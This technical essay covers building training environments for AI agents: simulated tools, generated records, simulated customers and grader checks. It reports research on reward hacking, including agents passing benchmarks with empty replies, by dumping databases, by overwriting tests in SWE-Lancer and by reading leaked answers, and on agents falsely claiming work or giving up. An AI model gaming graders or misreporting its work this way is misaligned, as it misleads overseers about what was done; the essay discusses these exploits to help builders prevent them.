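A builder can have a language model simulate the application instead of programming it. For example, when the agent calls a refund function, the model writes the reply a payment system would give. The model can also handle requests the builder didn't anticipate.

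In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate such simulators can be. They had GPT-4o attempt tasks in four existing text environments and recorded 70,000 rollouts in a simulated shop and 40,000 in each of the other three. For a fifth environment, they used a public dataset of 160,000 single function calls. They then fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the environment's next response.

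| Environment | What the agent does | Next state predicted exactly (Qwen / Llama) | Consistency ratio (Qwen / Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks | 99.9% / 99.7% | 0.96 / 0.98 |
| SciWorld | Laboratory experiments | 98.6% / 98.6% | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| TextWorld | Text adventure games | 70.6% / 70.5% | 0.92 / 0.88 |
| WebShop | Shopping for a described product | 79.1% / 77.2% | 0.67 / 0.76 |
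| StableToolBench | Single calls to varied tools | 48.9% / 49.3% | – |

Fine-tuning made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 77 per cent on ALFWorld with three examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. The TextWorld scores understate the simulators' accuracy because a correct description in different words counts as wrong.

The *consistency ratio* measures how well plans made in the simulator work in the real environment. In WebShop, GPT-4o succeeded in 29.4 per cent of tasks when acting in the real environment. When it acted in the Qwen simulator and the researchers replayed its actions in the real environment, 16.5 per cent succeeded, so the ratio is 16.5 / 29.4 = 0.56. The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* gives the average ratio for WebShop as around 70 per cent.

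The shop is difficult to simulate because a model can't determine which products the shop sells. When the researchers started the simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. They report this result only for GPT-4o, but it suggests a compromise in which a database supplies the facts and a model writes replies based on them.

Errors also did less damage than would be expected from their frequency. If a simulator is right 79 per cent of the time at each step and its errors are independent, only about 10 per cent of ten-step rollouts contain no errors. Yet plans carried over at about two-thirds of the real success rate, presumably because many errors concerned products the agent would not have bought anyway.

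For training, the simulator's rate of false successes matters more. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini succeeded at every task inside the Qwen simulator, but only 69 per cent of those attempts worked when replayed. If training had used the simulator's results, nearly a third of the rewards would have been false.

The simulators were also less reliable for agents that behaved differently from GPT-4o, whose rollouts they were trained on. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, GPT-4o-mini had a consistency ratio of 0.49 with a simulator trained on 4,000 GPT-4o rollouts, and 0.81 with one trained on 1,000 rollouts from each of four models. Because an agent's behaviour keeps changing during training, a simulator needs examples of clumsy and unusual behaviour as well as competent work.

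The fine-tuned simulators needed tens of thousands of rollouts from a working environment, so these results don't show that a model can replace an application nobody has built. A builder who already has a working environment can often train the agent in it directly. Using a simulator makes more sense when the real system is slow, expensive or available only for a limited time.

### When the reply is right and the state is wrong

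Business software poses a harder problem, since one action may change several records that the agent never sees. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 400 such actions from 167 of EnvScaler's generated applications. For each action, the model received the complete state, the function call and the function's source code, and had to predict the reply and list every change to the state. The correct answers came from running the code.

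The models predicted the state correctly at least 99 per cent of the time when an action changed nothing, but only 10 to 23 per cent of the time, depending on the model, when it changed something. Accuracy ranged from 36 to 72 per cent when the state changed in one place, and no model exceeded 4 per cent when it changed in five. Some larger updates were easier because they repeated a pattern, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

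The function that verifies a one-time password, for example, had to update five fields, including the time of verification, and all seven models got the result wrong. Qwen3.5 found all five fields but gave a time 34 seconds off, because the current time can't be determined from source code. However, only about a quarter of the failures with at least three changes involved a time or another value generated while the program ran.

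The replies were much more accurate than the predicted states. For four of the seven models, at least half of the wrong states with three or more changes came with exactly the right reply. At the refund desk, the agent might read "Refund approved" while the simulator does not record the approval. The error surfaces later, when the grader rejects a payment the agent had good reason to make.

Models also enforced rules that weren't in the code. In one test, a function should have accepted three wildlife observations, but four models rejected them. Three of those models called ordinary latitudes such as 38.75 invalid, and the fourth reported duplicates within a minute of each other, although the observations were more than eleven days apart. A simulated refund desk could similarly block a large payment because many companies do, even though the shop's own system would pay it.

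These scores and the 99 per cent on ALFWorld come from different kinds of test. Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their simulators on the environment they were testing and scored only the text and the success signal that the simulator returned. Liu and colleagues tested general models on unfamiliar applications and also scored the hidden records. Turning on the models' reasoning mode helped little. A 4-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned for the task got 45.3 per cent of all states right, against 42.3 per cent for the best general model without reasoning. Their test is strict, since one wrong field fails the whole prediction, and some of its groups contain only a handful of cases.

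Running the source code that the models were given would have produced the right answer every time and used less compute. Each training step in Wang and colleagues' experiment had 1,024 rollouts of up to 20 turns, so using a language model as the environment could require 20,480 model calls per step and nearly two million over the 96 steps of a full run.

### Starting from real tool descriptions

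A builder can also start with the documentation of real software, which lists each function's inputs and outputs. A program can use this to work out which functions produce the inputs that others need. If a flight search returns a flight number and a booking function requires one, the two can form part of a task. Wang and colleagues describe several projects that map these connections in tool graphs and sample sequences of calls from them. One of these projects, AutoForge, produced ten environments from tool documentation.

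Basing the functions on real documentation lets the agent practise with realistic names, inputs and formats. But documentation doesn't store anything, so the builder still has to choose whether a program, a language model or the real service runs behind the functions. MCP-Universe uses real services, so Wang and colleagues had to leave out its tasks that required logging in to GitHub or Notion.

Documentation also contains little about how a particular company uses the software. The manual for a payment system doesn't include the shop's approval limit, so the builder has to get such rules from the shop.

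### Where the records come from

An application without records gives an agent nothing to work on. Pandya and colleagues use public data where a rich source exists. EchoStay, their lodging marketplace, has real listings, hosts, reviews and amenities from Inside Airbnb, a public collection of rental data. EchoForum contains 2.55 million comments from a public forum collection. For email, calendars, banking and health records, where they had no such source, they generated the data. The ten full applications contain:

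| World | Application | Tables | Rows | Some of the contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoMail | Email | 13 | 5,200 | 1,100 emails, 374 contacts |
| EchoCalendar | Calendar and mail | 13 | 2,200 | 196 events, 374 contacts |
| EchoChat | Team messaging | 15 | 34,700 | 188 channels, 3,200 users |
| EchoML | Machine-learning platform | 11 | 3,300 | 173 models, 444 datasets |
| EchoForge | Software collaboration | 15 | 705,000 | 175 projects, 81,000 issues |
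| EchoBank | Online banking | 10 | 1,800 | 100 accounts, 672 bills |
| EchoCare | Health billing and authorisation | 14 | 2,800 | 250 prior authorisations, 200 orders |
| EchoForum | Social forums | 11 | 4,000,000 | 127,000 posts, 662,000 users |
| EchoTunes | Music streaming | 42 | 21,500 | 2,500 songs, 544 playlists |
| EchoStay | Lodging marketplace | 23 | 180,000 | 3,700 listings, 5,400 bookings |

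The figures for EchoBank contain an error, because Pandya and colleagues also list 4,100 transactions for it, more than its total number of rows. The table still shows that a world can be much larger when public data exist, as EchoForum has nearly 800 times as many rows as EchoMail. The applications in Agent World Model are far smaller than either, averaging 129 records, or about seven per table.

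Public data mostly cover what anyone can see without logging in. Reviews of a flat are public, for example, but the owner's bookings and messages aren't. A builder using a public dataset usually has to generate the private records and make them consistent with the public data.

Company records are more realistic, and firms such as micro1 will pay heavily for them. Before anyone can train on them, the builder has to *de-identify* them by removing or replacing whatever could identify a person. This can break the connections that made the records valuable. If "Maria Keller" becomes "Anna Roth" in the email archive but "Julia Stein" in the support tickets, the agent can no longer tell that they are the same person. The builder therefore needs to apply one list of replacements across all systems, including the text of messages and attachments. If the builder also changes the dates, moving them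 all by the same number of whole weeks preserves the intervals between them and keeps a meeting "on Thursday" on a Thursday.

Replacing names may not be enough to protect people, because colleagues could still recognise the only employee in a small office who took six months of leave. Deleting such details makes the data safer, but it may also remove the reason a manager approved an unusual request.

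Generated records avoid most of these privacy problems, and the builder can include rare situations on purpose. But the records can be too tidy or contradict one another. Pandya and colleagues require their generated data to be dense and internally consistent, "not a handful of placeholder rows".

### One person in three systems

Suppose the agent receives this task: "Move my meeting with the customer who reported the failed invoice export to Friday." It has to find the ticket, identify the customer, find her email address and search the calendar for a meeting that lists that address as a participant.

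In a consistent world, the ticket belongs to customer 4417, Maria Keller. Her address is the same in the email application and the meeting invitation, and an email from Tuesday mentions the failed export. The agent can confirm at each step that it has the right person.

If the builder generates the three applications separately, the ticket might name Maria Keller while the email contact is "Maria Kellner" and the calendar lists a participant called "M. Keller" with an unknown address. The reference solution still requires the agent to move that meeting. An agent that checks the address finds no match, stops, and gets no reward. One that relies on the similar name gets the full reward, so training reinforces guessing who people are.

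Consistency alone doesn't prevent this. If the company has only one Keller, searching for that surname always finds the right person, and the agent never needs to check. A second Maria Keller in another department makes the check necessary. Density matters because it creates these ambiguities. A world with 374 contacts can contain several people with similar names, old addresses and unrelated meetings on the same day, but a seven-row table can hold few of these. Adding thousands of irrelevant records wouldn't help, though, if none could be mistaken for the right one.

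A practical solution is to create the people first. One master list gives each person a permanent number, a name, an email address, a job and a start date, and all the applications take their records of people from it. A program can then check that every email address belongs to exactly one person, that every participant in a meeting exists and that nobody sent an email before joining the company. A database can enforce some of these rules within one application, but the builder has to write the checks that compare records across applications.

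Some contradictions belong in the simulated world, such as the mismatched order counts at Cirrus Sleep. The builder should know about each one, and the agent should be able to find out which record to trust. The difference between Keller and Kellner is a mistake, because nobody planned it and the agent has no way to find out which is correct.

### Clocks and outside events

In a real office, other people keep working while the agent does. A colleague might book the last free meeting room, or a customer might withdraw a complaint. Echoverse's calendar does not change on its own, and the applications in Agent World Model change only when the agent calls a function. This makes rollouts easy to repeat, but an agent trained there can safely assume that what it read ten steps ago is still true.

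A builder can make the environment change during a task and still keep it repeatable by giving it its own clock and a list of future events. Suppose each action takes one simulated minute and a colleague is due to book the meeting room at minute six. An agent that finds the room free at minute two and tries to reserve it at minute eight will fail unless it looks for another room. All attempts in a training group start with the same clock and list, so the comparison remains fair. If the clock followed real time instead, the booking would happen after fewer actions on a slower computer.

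Other events should depend on what the agent does. At the refund desk, the supervisor's reply could arrive 30 minutes after the agent sends its request. The agent needs a way to wait or work on something else in the meantime.

All applications have to use the same simulated clock. Generated code often reads the computer's current time by default. If the email application does this while the calendar is fixed in January, a message sent during the task may be dated months after the meeting it concerns.

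Outside events also complicate grading. Suppose the task is to cancel a meeting, but the organiser cancels it herself before the agent acts. A grader that only compares the database before and after will reward an agent that did nothing. The application therefore needs to record who made each change and when. The builder also has to decide what counts as success when somebody else has already done the job. In this case, the agent should probably notice the cancellation and tell the user.

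## Simulating users and colleagues

The repaired refund desk has a supervisor who answers requests, but its customers still do little more than submit tickets. Real customers and colleagues affect what the agent should do in several ways:

| What the person does | At the refund desk | What the agent may learn if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Holds information the agent lacks | The customer knows which of two lamps arrived broken | To guess instead of asking |
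| Changes their mind | She prefers a replacement after hearing that a refund takes ten days | To carry out the first request regardless |
| Gives or withholds permission | The supervisor approves a 300-euro refund or refuses it | To act without asking |
| Objects | The customer points out that the agent refunded the wrong lamp | To treat its first answer as final |
| Accepts a report that the agent is stuck | A colleague takes over a ticket whose order number doesn't exist | To keep trying whatever happens |

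A *simulated user* is a program, usually a language model, that plays the person the agent works for. The same method can simulate a supervisor or a colleague. These simulated people are part of the environment because their replies help determine what happens after each of the agent's actions. Unrealistic behavior by a simulated customer is therefore a transition error, as is a bug in a refund function.

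### A customer with hidden instructions

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design for testing customer-service agents that many later projects use. The agent receives a policy document and a set of functions, while a second language model plays the customer from an instruction that the agent never sees. The benchmark has 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline.

In one task, the simulated customer is Mei Davis. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She has to mention both requests together. If the shop allows only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is in debt, sad and very brief. The instruction specifies her goal, her persona, what she should reveal and how she should respond if she can't have everything.

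The simulated customer sees the conversation but not the agent's function calls, and it ends the conversation by writing a stop marker. The grader then checks that the database matches the single correct outcome, in which the agent has returned the bottle and changed nothing else. It also searches the agent's messages for the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

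Making sure only one outcome is correct takes a lot of work. If the instruction doesn't name a payment method, for example, the customer may choose a different one in each attempt, and the grader will reject some good attempts. Yao and colleagues revised each instruction after watching an agent attempt the task, and ran every shop task more than 40 times to look for remaining ambiguities.

The shop's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before a return, but the grader can still give full reward to an agent that skips this step, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. This makes some benchmark scores too high, and if the grader were used for training, it would teach the agent that confirmation is optional.

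### Giving the customer a phone

A language model playing a customer can also invent facts. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) limits this by giving the customer a simulated phone with 30 functions. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the customer calls a function to check and reports the result. A program stores the phone's state, so the model doesn't have to make up the answer. The customer in each telecoms task is also randomly assigned a persona who knows the subject well, a persona with little technical knowledge, or no persona.

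Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made errors in 16 per cent of cases in the telecoms tasks, including critical errors in 6 per cent. In the older shop tasks, the rates were 40 and 12 per cent. If errors occur independently at these rates, a training group of eight attempts would contain at least one critical error about 64 per cent of the time in the shop tasks and 39 per cent of the time in the telecoms tasks.

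The phone also made the tasks harder in a realistic way. Agents succeeded around 20 per cent less often when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled every function themselves. A simulation that lets the agent do everything itself therefore leaves out much of the difficulty of technical support.

The refund desk's supervisor can work the same way, with a program making and recording each decision and a language model writing only the message.

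### How simulated customers differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people. Three separate groups of participants covered all 165 tasks, using the same instructions, agent and grader. The study compared their behaviour with that of 31 language models in the same role.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison on 18 of the shop tasks, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Both studies found that the simulated customers were too polite:

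| Share of the customer's messages | People | Simulated customer | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Containing a politeness marker such as "please" | 19.9% | 39.2% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Containing a question | 9.8% | 18.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |

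Zhou and colleagues' figures for simulated users come from GPT-4o, an older model, but the researchers found similar patterns in other models. Simulators often gave a name, email address, order number and date in one message, while people might just say that they needed help with a return. Simulators also complained less than people did and were more willing to try another approach when something went wrong.

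This made the agent's work easier, and it succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people but up to 77.8 per cent of those with simulated customers. On a combined index of behaviour, ratings and task outcomes, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The participants were also playing roles, with no real problem or money of their own at stake, so the gap between simulated and real customers could be different.

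Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. In *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82.4 to 84.4 per cent of τ-bench tasks when leading commercial models played the customer. The paper gives 63.6 per cent when people played the customer. Zhou and colleagues obtained the same figure with an older agent, GPT-5.2, so Phan and colleagues may have reused it. If they did, part of the gap comes from GPT-5.5 being a stronger agent.

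Simulators can also make tasks too hard. Seshadri and colleagues chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, set by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60 per cent of simulated runs. Some of the differences between simulated and human results are probably due to chance, because an agent can fail a task five times in a row through bad luck, which puts that task in the hardest group.

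The overall averages were close, at 45.2 per cent with American participants and 50 per cent with the simulator, because of how the researchers chose the tasks. A builder who compared only the averages would miss the errors on individual tasks.

The results also varied with the customer's dialect. Agents succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's predictions were also less accurate for the second group, with an average error of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for the first.

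Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real customers to see who had caused each failure. The agent alone caused 48.9 per cent of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5 per cent of those with real customers. The customer alone caused 40.0 per cent of the failures in the simulated conversations and 62.2 per cent in the real ones. Real customers misread instructions and leave things out, so agents need practice at noticing and correcting such mistakes.

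In a small test in *UserRL* (2025), however, agents tended to do better with people than with simulated users. But the people were five computer science students who mainly judged the agent's questions and guesses in two games. Unlike customers trying to return an order, they had no reason to be difficult.

### Why a satisfied customer can't be the grader

Zhou and colleagues also asked their participants whether the agent had completed the task. They judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33 per cent of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

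Some of this disagreement comes from faults in the benchmark. Later audits found errors in this version's tasks and rewards, and a single score of 1 or 0 doesn't show whether the agent completed a request or correctly refused it. The customer also sees only part of what happened, and will probably be happy with a 300-euro refund that the shop never authorised. The training environment should therefore record customer satisfaction separately from compliance with the shop's rules, and require both only where the shop does.

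Adjusting the simulator's instructions has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues found that asking it to be less polite improved its predictions for some groups. In a small trial of 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. A builder who tells the simulator to be impatient should check whether its behavior has also changed in other ways.

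### Does a better simulated user train a better agent?

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this question with people. They trained copies of the same small model, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to act like a user. Another was the same language model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

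The researchers then recruited 283 people to work on blog posts, stories and personal statements. Each participant worked with two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply each time. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6 per cent of comparisons with the untrained model, which is within the margin of error of chance. The one trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1 per cent against the untrained model and 57.3 per cent against the other trained assistant.

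In automated tests, adding personas and realistic opening messages to the role-playing user helped but didn't close the gap. Using a larger model for the role-playing user brought no significant gain, but fine-tuning a larger model as the user produced a better assistant. The choice of simulator made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

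This is good evidence that the simulated user matters for collaborative writing, but a refund agent also has to use tools and follow rules, and a user model trained on ordinary chats may simulate its customers poorly. UserLM-8B, another model trained on such chats, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

Phan and colleagues trained MIMESIS, their simulated user, on human conversations and on people's own explanations of why they wrote each message. They also rewarded it for 13 realistic habits, such as giving incomplete answers and gradually changing the requirements. They trained one agent with MIMESIS as the user and another with GPT-5.5. Across eight environments, the agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine simulated users that neither agent had trained with, averaging 29.54 compared with 26.10. Phan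 and colleagues did not test the agents with people.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, found that a more difficult user doesn't necessarily produce a better agent. They replaced sentences in a simulated customer's replies with a note that they were inaudible. The customer didn't know which sentences the agent had missed. With a sentence-loss rate of 40 per cent, a model with 4 billion parameters achieved these success rates on shop tasks from τ²-bench:

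| Training | Tested with clear replies | Tested with missing sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 32.0% |
| With clear replies | 53.9% | 41.2% |
| With missing sentences | 47.1% | 39.2% |

Training with incomplete replies didn't make the agent better at handling them. On a second benchmark, training with clear replies and training with incomplete ones also gave nearly equal results, and mixing the two didn't help beyond the normal variation between runs. When told to ask more questions, the agent asked five times as often after a missing sentence, but its success rate barely changed.

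One explanation is that standard GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, so it penalises a useful question in a failed attempt along with the mistake that caused the failure. Bao and colleagues had the agent keep a hidden note of what the task required, what was missing and what it had tried. Their method then compared turns from different attempts that had reached the same situation. On the second benchmark, this raised a smaller model's success rate with incomplete replies from 72.0 to 76.8 per cent. The agent also received a little fine-tuning first, so the method may not account for the whole gain.

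These results don't contradict those of Suh and colleagues, because randomly deleting sentences is different from copying how people behave. A real customer who forgets an order number can usually find it in an email when asked. A builder should therefore model why the information is missing, and check that the training method can reward the agent for asking the question that recovers it.

### When nobody can accept a report of failure

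*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a 2026 forum post, suggests that language models cheat on tasks so often partly because their training environments lack simulated users.

Suppose an agent has tried every legitimate way to fix a bug and failed. An honest programmer would tell the person who assigned the work. But if the training environment has no user, the agent has nobody to report to and earns nothing for admitting failure. Only further attempts can earn a reward, so training favours persistence, including attempts to trick the grader.

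Second, adding a few impossible tasks doesn't fully solve this. A builder might ask the agent to edit a file that doesn't exist and reward it for reporting that the file is missing. The agent discovers problems like this within a few steps. If no long task rewards a report of failure, the agent can learn that reporting failure works early on but never after hours of effort. This could even remove a habit of reporting failure that the model had before training.

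Third, different suppliers may create simulated users who want different things. One may reward the agent for asking about an unclear request, while another may reward only a finished product. An agent can adapt if it recognises the supplier's style. Otherwise, it may learn to proceed without asking because that is the safest choice across suppliers. The post compares this with training on human ratings, where disagreement between raters may have encouraged vague answers that nobody strongly disliked.

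The author calls these ideas speculative and admits having "no direct evidence" that simulated users are often careless and inconsistent. The replies add little evidence and mostly discuss the post's other suggestion, that constant failure in training produces something like desperation. One reader argues that trying unusual methods is sensible when normal ones fail, and that the real problem is which methods a model will consider. Another replies that this is sensible only if the problem is important enough, and that asking the user first is often better.

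Published experiments support parts of the argument. In Agent World Model, where declining was never the right answer, training made one model worse at recognising when no available function fitted a request. Simulated users also differ considerably. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent. Suh and colleagues found that the assistant trained with the simplest role-playing user scored 88.5 out of 100 with that user but 72.9 with the fine-tuned user.

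The results from MIMESIS count somewhat against the third step, because training with one simulated user improved performance with nine others. Agents can evidently learn some habits that work with many users. But none of these experiments compared training with and without someone who could accept a report of failure, so they don't test the central claim. The author suggests that a small team could investigate that claim in a month or two, given a representative sample of the laboratories' environments.

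### Rewarding an honest report

Suppose a refund ticket has an order number that doesn't exist. The agent has an incentive to continue anyway, because reporting the problem earns 0 while continuing earns an average of 0.02. The grader wrongly accepts one attempt in 50, perhaps after the agent refunds somebody else's order.

If four of eight attempts report the problem and four continue, training never favours reporting. About 92 per cent of such groups contain no success, so the agent learns nothing from them. In nearly all the others, one attempt succeeds. The mean reward is then 0.125, so that attempt has an advantage of +0.875 and the other seven have −0.125 each. The combined advantage is +0.5 for the four attempts that continued and −0.5 for the four honest reports.

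The environment can also include a user who gives a reward of 1 for a correct report. If every continued attempt fails, each report has an advantage of +0.5 and each continued attempt has an advantage of −0.5, so the agent quickly learns to report this problem.

However, an agent often can't tell whether a task is impossible or just difficult. Suppose that 10 tasks in 100 are impossible and the agent solves the other 90 in one attempt out of ten. A false report earns nothing. The expected total reward depends on how much a correct report is worth:

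| What the agent does | Correct report earns 0 | Correct report earns 0.5 | Correct report earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continues | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Always reports failure | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Reports only the impossible tasks | 9 | 14 | 19 |

If a correct report earns 1, an agent that can't tell the tasks apart does best by giving up on all of them, which earns 10 without solving anything. A reward of 0.5 removes this incentive, but only at this level of difficulty. If the agent solves 2.5 per cent of the possible tasks, always continuing earns 2.45 and always giving up earns 5. Builders often choose tasks with success rates this low to teach new skills, so the danger of teaching the agent to give up is greatest on those tasks.

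τ-bench has a version of this problem. Its agents can transfer a customer to a human, and in some tasks the right outcome is to leave the database unchanged. Unless such a task also requires particular information in the agent's messages, an agent that transfers the customer immediately earns the same reward as one that investigates and correctly refuses.

It would be better for the user to ask why the agent is stuck and for the verifier to check the reason. At the refund desk, "I can't do this" would earn nothing, while "order 5512 doesn't exist, and this customer has no other orders" would earn the full reward if it matched the database. An agent that always gives up and guesses the right reason one time in five would then earn 2 instead of 10, well below the 9.2 it would earn by always continuing.

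Some obstacles also need to appear late in a task. The agent might find the order, confirm the damage and get approval, only to learn that the customer's bank account has closed. If every impossible ticket fails at the first search, the agent can learn that any ticket that gets past that search must be possible.

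## Checking tasks and graders before training

In a training log, a task that nobody can complete produces the same row of zeros as a task that is merely hard, and a grader that accepts false reports produces a rising score. Builders therefore have to look for both faults beforehand. A cheap method is to write a few attempts by hand, run them through the verifier and see whether each earns the reward it deserves. For the 300-euro ticket at the refund desk, the attempts could look like this:

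| Check | Scripted attempt | Correct reward | What the agent learns if the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task has a solution | Get approval, pay, close the ticket | 1 | Nothing, or how to fool the grader |
| Doing nothing fails | Stop immediately | 0 | To leave tickets alone |
| A false claim fails | Write "I've refunded your order" without paying | 0 | To report work it hasn't done |
| A correct but unusual solution passes | Divide the refund between the two cards the customer paid with | 1 | To guess the builder's preferred method |
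| The state resets | Repeat the other four attempts after a success | The same as before | To rely on what earlier attempts left behind |

It makes sense to test the grader on the full solution first, because a grader with a bug that makes it reject everything will correctly reject idle agents and false claims. The bug shows up only when someone submits correct work.

### Proving that a solution exists

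*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for tests of AI agents and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant skill or fail despite having it, and seven had graders that misjudged results. One recommendation is an *oracle solver*, a script that completes the task automatically.

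The script must use the same controls as the agent. If it writes the refund directly into the database, it doesn't test whether the refund button works. In Echoverse, the software agents that test the pages can also read the application's source code, so they can distinguish a goal that no sequence of clicks can reach from one that is only difficult. Pandya and colleagues avoid the simpler rule of keeping every task that a strong model can solve, because it would bias the collection toward that model's strengths.

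If the grader is sound, an impossible task only wastes computing, and the usual difficulty filter removes it anyway. But the filter can keep an impossible task if the grader sometimes accepts failed attempts, and every reward on that task then goes to an attempt that should have been rejected. For example, if the grader wrongly accepts one attempt in four, the task has a 68 per cent chance of having one, two or three of four attempts accepted, which is the range that Echoverse keeps.

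### Silence, flooding and tampering

τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, contains tasks in which the agent should refuse, such as a request to change a ticket that the airline does not allow anyone to change. They make up 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the shop tasks. The grader mostly checks that the database is unchanged, so an agent that returns empty replies passes them all. Zhu and colleagues point out that this agent would beat one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35 per cent on the airline tasks.

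From the first step of training, the same fault would reward an agent for doing nothing. When the right outcome is no change, the grader needs other evidence of work, such as a log entry showing that the agent opened the ticket and a reply giving the correct reason for refusing.

An agent can also pass some τ-bench tasks by printing the entire database, because the grader searches the reply for text from the database. This works in 2 per cent of the airline tasks and 3.6 per cent of the retail tasks.

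SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, had a more serious weakness because it kept its tests in a password-protected archive in the agent's own file system. Even without the password, the agent could see the names of the files and overwrite them. Replacing the tests with a statement that 1 equals 1 gave a perfect score without any programming. Builders should therefore check their graders with scripted agents that cheat, including one that says nothing, one that says everything and one that edits the grader.

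### Database, screenshot or the agent's word

Suppose the agent clicks "Refund" and the page shows "Processing", but the payment fails a moment later because the customer's card has expired. The agent writes that it has refunded the order. A grader that reads only this message gives full reward. A grader that sees only the last screenshot has to guess, and "Processing" gives some support to the agent's claim. A grader that checks the payments table can detect that the refund was never paid.

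Echoverse grades from the database in three ways:

- If the task is to change something, a program lists every difference between a fresh copy of the database and its state after the attempt. The list must contain the required change.
- If the task is to find something out, the agent's answer must match one that a database query produced when the builder created the task.
- If the task requires both, the reward is the lower of the two scores.

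A language model makes the final comparison, since an exact match would reject "$288" for a price of $287.62. The model receives only the goal, the reference and either the answer or the list of changes, not the screenshots or the agent's description of its work. It therefore only has to check, for example, whether two amounts agree, which is far easier than judging whether fifty steps on a website achieved their purpose.

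A grader that reads stored records can still be wrong. CVE-Bench, which tests agents on attacking websites, counted one kind of attack as successful if a command to pause the database appeared in a log, even if the command never ran. An agent could therefore pass by writing the command anywhere in a query. According to Zhu and colleagues, this inflated scores by 32.5 per cent. The refund desk would have the same problem if the agent could write its own row in the approvals table.

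The two groups also disagree about side effects. Echoverse allows extra changes, which is reasonable for a starred email, but at the refund desk it would give full reward to an agent that refunds the entire queue to refund one customer. Zhu and colleagues recommend also checking what should have stayed the same. A builder can list the fields that may change freely and fail any attempt that changes any other field. Pandya and colleagues also accept extra information in answers, so their rule needs a test with an agent that lists every possible answer.

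Checking the database reveals little about the middle of a long task, when most states are neither right nor wrong. Echoverse therefore added a second reward to its reinforcement learning run, from a model that looks at screenshots and judges whether each step had an effect. This brings back some of the risk of grading by appearance, so the final step gets no reward from this judge if the database shows that the task failed, and stopping with the wrong result is penalized. The success rate on held-out tasks, graded without the step judge, rose from 58.8 to 68.0 per cent, but the run does not show how much each reward contributed.

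### Solutions the builder did not expect

SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix bugs in real open-source software. Each task comes from a repair that a programmer made, and the model's fix counts as correct if it passes the tests written for that repair, which the model doesn't see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`, the name the original programmer happened to choose. The task description never mentions the function, so a working repair that gives it a different name fails. In another task, the tests check for all three problems fixed in the original repair, but the description covers only one.

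Training on these tasks would reward attempts that guessed the missing requirement, which a model might do from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a parameter that the task didn't state, from a later release of the software. Training environments based on public projects could reinforce such recall at the expense of reading the task.

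To find these faults, the builder can ask two people who haven't seen the reference solution to do the job and then grade their work. At the refund desk, one might request the supervisor's approval by form and the other by chat. The grader must accept both methods if the shop does.

### A clean start for every attempt

If the first of eight attempts refunds an order and the refund remains in the database, the other seven start with the task already done. A grader that checks only whether a refund exists will reward them even if they do nothing. If the payment system blocks a second refund for the same order, a grader that requires a new refund will fail all seven, even if the agents behave correctly.

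Echoverse gives each rollout its own copy of the database and grades only what changed in that copy. But data can still be left over outside the database, in files, browser sessions or memory. KernelBench, a test of writing programs for graphics processors, left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them.

Restoring the starting state also doesn't help if that state contains the solution. SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, drew its tasks from the history of software projects. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

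### Repairing the world before trusting a failure

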